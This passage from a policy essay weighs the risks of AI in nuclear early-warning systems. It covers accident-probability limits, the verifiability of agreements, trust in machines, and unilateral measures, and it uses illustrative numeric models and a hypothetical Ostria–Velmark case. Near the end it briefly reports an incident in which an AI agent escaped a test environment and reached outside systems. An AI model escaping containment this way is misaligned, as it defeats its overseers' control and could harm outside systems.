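A year later, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argued that excluding certain types of advanced AI does not guarantee a low risk of accidental nuclear use. This criticism seems to apply to the moratorium too. They would prefer states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year, an approach modeled on nuclear power regulation. By 1986, American regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

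To check a warning system against such a limit, engineers would draw an event tree, a diagram of the ways in which one error could lead to a launch. Suppose software reports nonexistent missiles once in ten years. Other sensors fail to expose the error one time in 100, the crew then misses it one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in 100. The yearly probability is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million

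These figures are invented, and Saltini and Pan give no measured rates. The result also depends heavily on how often the safeguards fail together. If the data that fooled the sensors also fooled the crew half the time, the probability would be 50 times higher. Testing couldn't confirm the total, because by the 3/*n* rule, that would take 30 million years without an accident.

A numerical limit on risk would make sharing more necessary, because two states using different methods could report the same number for very different risks. Saltini and Pan accept that states might be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

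### If agreements cannot be verified

Lin, writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, is more pessimistic about agreements. Lin points out that it is hard to know which software a state is running, and that a determined state could easily disguise the purpose of any code that inspectors read. States would also have to give up useful capabilities in return for a promise they couldn't check. Lin concludes that states should not rely on agreements to forgo AI in their nuclear forces. An article in *War on the Rocks* instead urges the United States to pursue agreements with other nuclear powers on AI in nuclear systems.

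Lin thinks states are in a better position to reduce the risks from their own systems, and lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. A warning classifier fully meets at most one of them.

| Condition that lowers the risk (Lin) | Does a warning classifier meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Partly, since commercial image recognition uses similar methods |
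| People have time to review the output | Barely, because they may have only minutes |
| Testers can check the output against a clear truth | Yes for recorded launches, no for a mass attack |
| The rest of the system can work without the AI | Yes, if crews keep the older software and practise using it |
| Safeguards can limit the worst results of a failure | Partly, since independent sensors can expose a false alarm but nobody can recall a ballistic missile |

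Lin's argument does not rule out sharing either. It concerns promises to limit AI, and a state that describes its test methods hasn't accepted a limit that a rival would need to verify. Lin also welcomes informal talks among experts from the nuclear powers. Sharing could help states apply the six conditions, for example by showing how a rival checks that crews can still work without the AI.

### Fewer false warnings, more trust

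A simple model shows how sharing could increase the risk of war even if it improved the software:

risk of a mistaken launch = rate of false warnings × chance that leaders act on one

Suppose that a false warning reaches a state's leaders once every ten years, that they would act on one in 10,000 such warnings, and that sharing halves the rate of false warnings. The table shows what happens as trust in the software changes. All the figures are illustrative.

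| Situation | False warnings | Chance that leaders act on one | Mistaken launches per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | One in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Sharing, trust unchanged | One in 20 years | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Sharing, trust doubled | One in 20 years | 2 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Sharing, trust tripled | One in 20 years | 3 in 10,000 | 15 |

If sharing halves the first term but greater trust in the machine triples the second, the risk rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). With the first term halved, the risk falls only if the second term less than doubles.

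Some extra trust would be reasonable, because an alarm is more likely to be real when there are fewer false ones. In the earlier crisis example, halving the false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real from 78 to 88 per cent. If leaders' willingness to act rose only in that proportion, the risk would still fall by about 44 per cent. Halving the false alarms can at most double the chance that an alarm is real, so the evidence would not justify tripling trust.

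The model counts only mistaken launches. It leaves out missed attacks, which a state may fear more, and launches unrelated to warning.

Engineers can measure the first term in peacetime by counting false alarms on recorded launches and in silent trials. There is much less evidence that sharing would reduce it. The closest example is the program researchers tested on the Vienna network's shared data, but the improvement described earlier was in missed events rather than false alarms, and the states had shared data, not test methods.

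The second term is harder to measure, because no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons on a false warning. None of the six American threat assessment conferences counted up to the early 1980s led to a launch, so the equation behind the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the chance of a launch per conference. The true figure is surely far lower, but six conferences are too few to show how much lower.

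Experiments give conflicting evidence about which way trust might move. In the studies of automation bias, students and radiologists often followed wrong advice, while players in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues trusted human advisers more than machines. One possible explanation, from Horowitz, is that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount.

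Horowitz cites the Patriot missile system as one example of too much trust. In 2003, its operators fired on their own side because they believed its false identifications. As an example of too little trust, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better rifles were already mature. Horowitz presents the three stages as a conceptual model and says there is too little experience with military AI to support even a weak empirical claim about nuclear stability.

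If the model is right, the effect of sharing would depend on its timing. Sharing good test results could be dangerous while leaders trusted the software too much, but useful later if they ignored correct evidence that a warning was false. Horowitz adds that slightly too much distrust might be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

### What a state can do alone

A state can keep AI out of some functions without a rival's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report recommends barring AI from the most sensitive ones, such as launch authority. Participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance, and more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support. Gryazin adds that layered barriers should stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their role, and cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside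 systems.

Keeping machine learning out of warning systems would avoid its errors but also forgo any reduction in false alarms it might have brought. A rival that can't see the restriction may keep assuming the worst, so a state would gain more by explaining how it enforces the restriction.

Lengthening decision time affects the second term of the model. Supporters of AI hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time, but some workshop participants feared that it would encourage leaders to decide faster. Gryazin favours gaining time by de-alerting, which means making missiles slower to launch. Lin notes that giving up missiles in silos would remove the need to launch them on warning to save them, but takes no position on whether states should do so.

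If extra time let leaders expose nine in ten of the false warnings they would otherwise have acted on, the risk would fall by 90 per cent. Halving the number of false warnings would cut it by 50 per cent. Taking missiles off alert has its own danger, because a state that put them back on alert in a crisis could frighten its rival. The workshop report recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology before adopting it. Participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for doing so.

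Internal reviews, including fail-safe reviews, can examine the real software, secret data and completed test reports, none of which a rival is likely to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that American reviewers test AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks to see how the software and the operators respond. Such tests would provide some of the missing evidence about trust. But reviewers may share the assumptions of the people who built the system, so a rival's list of questions could reveal an omission that no insider had noticed.

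Ostria's own measures do little to prevent errors in Velmark. Suppose each state has a risk of 10 mistaken launches per million years, for a total of 20. If Ostria cuts its risk by 90 per cent by lengthening its decision time, the total falls to 11. If sharing cuts both states' risks by 10 per cent, the total falls to 18. On these invented figures, Ostria should lengthen its decision time first. Velmark would then account for 10 of the remaining 11 mistaken launches per million years, and sharing is one of the few ways Ostria could reduce that risk.

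Ostria could also give up some of the missiles best suited to a first strike. If Velmark's leaders could see that it had done so, they would be less likely to believe a false alarm about a surprise attack.
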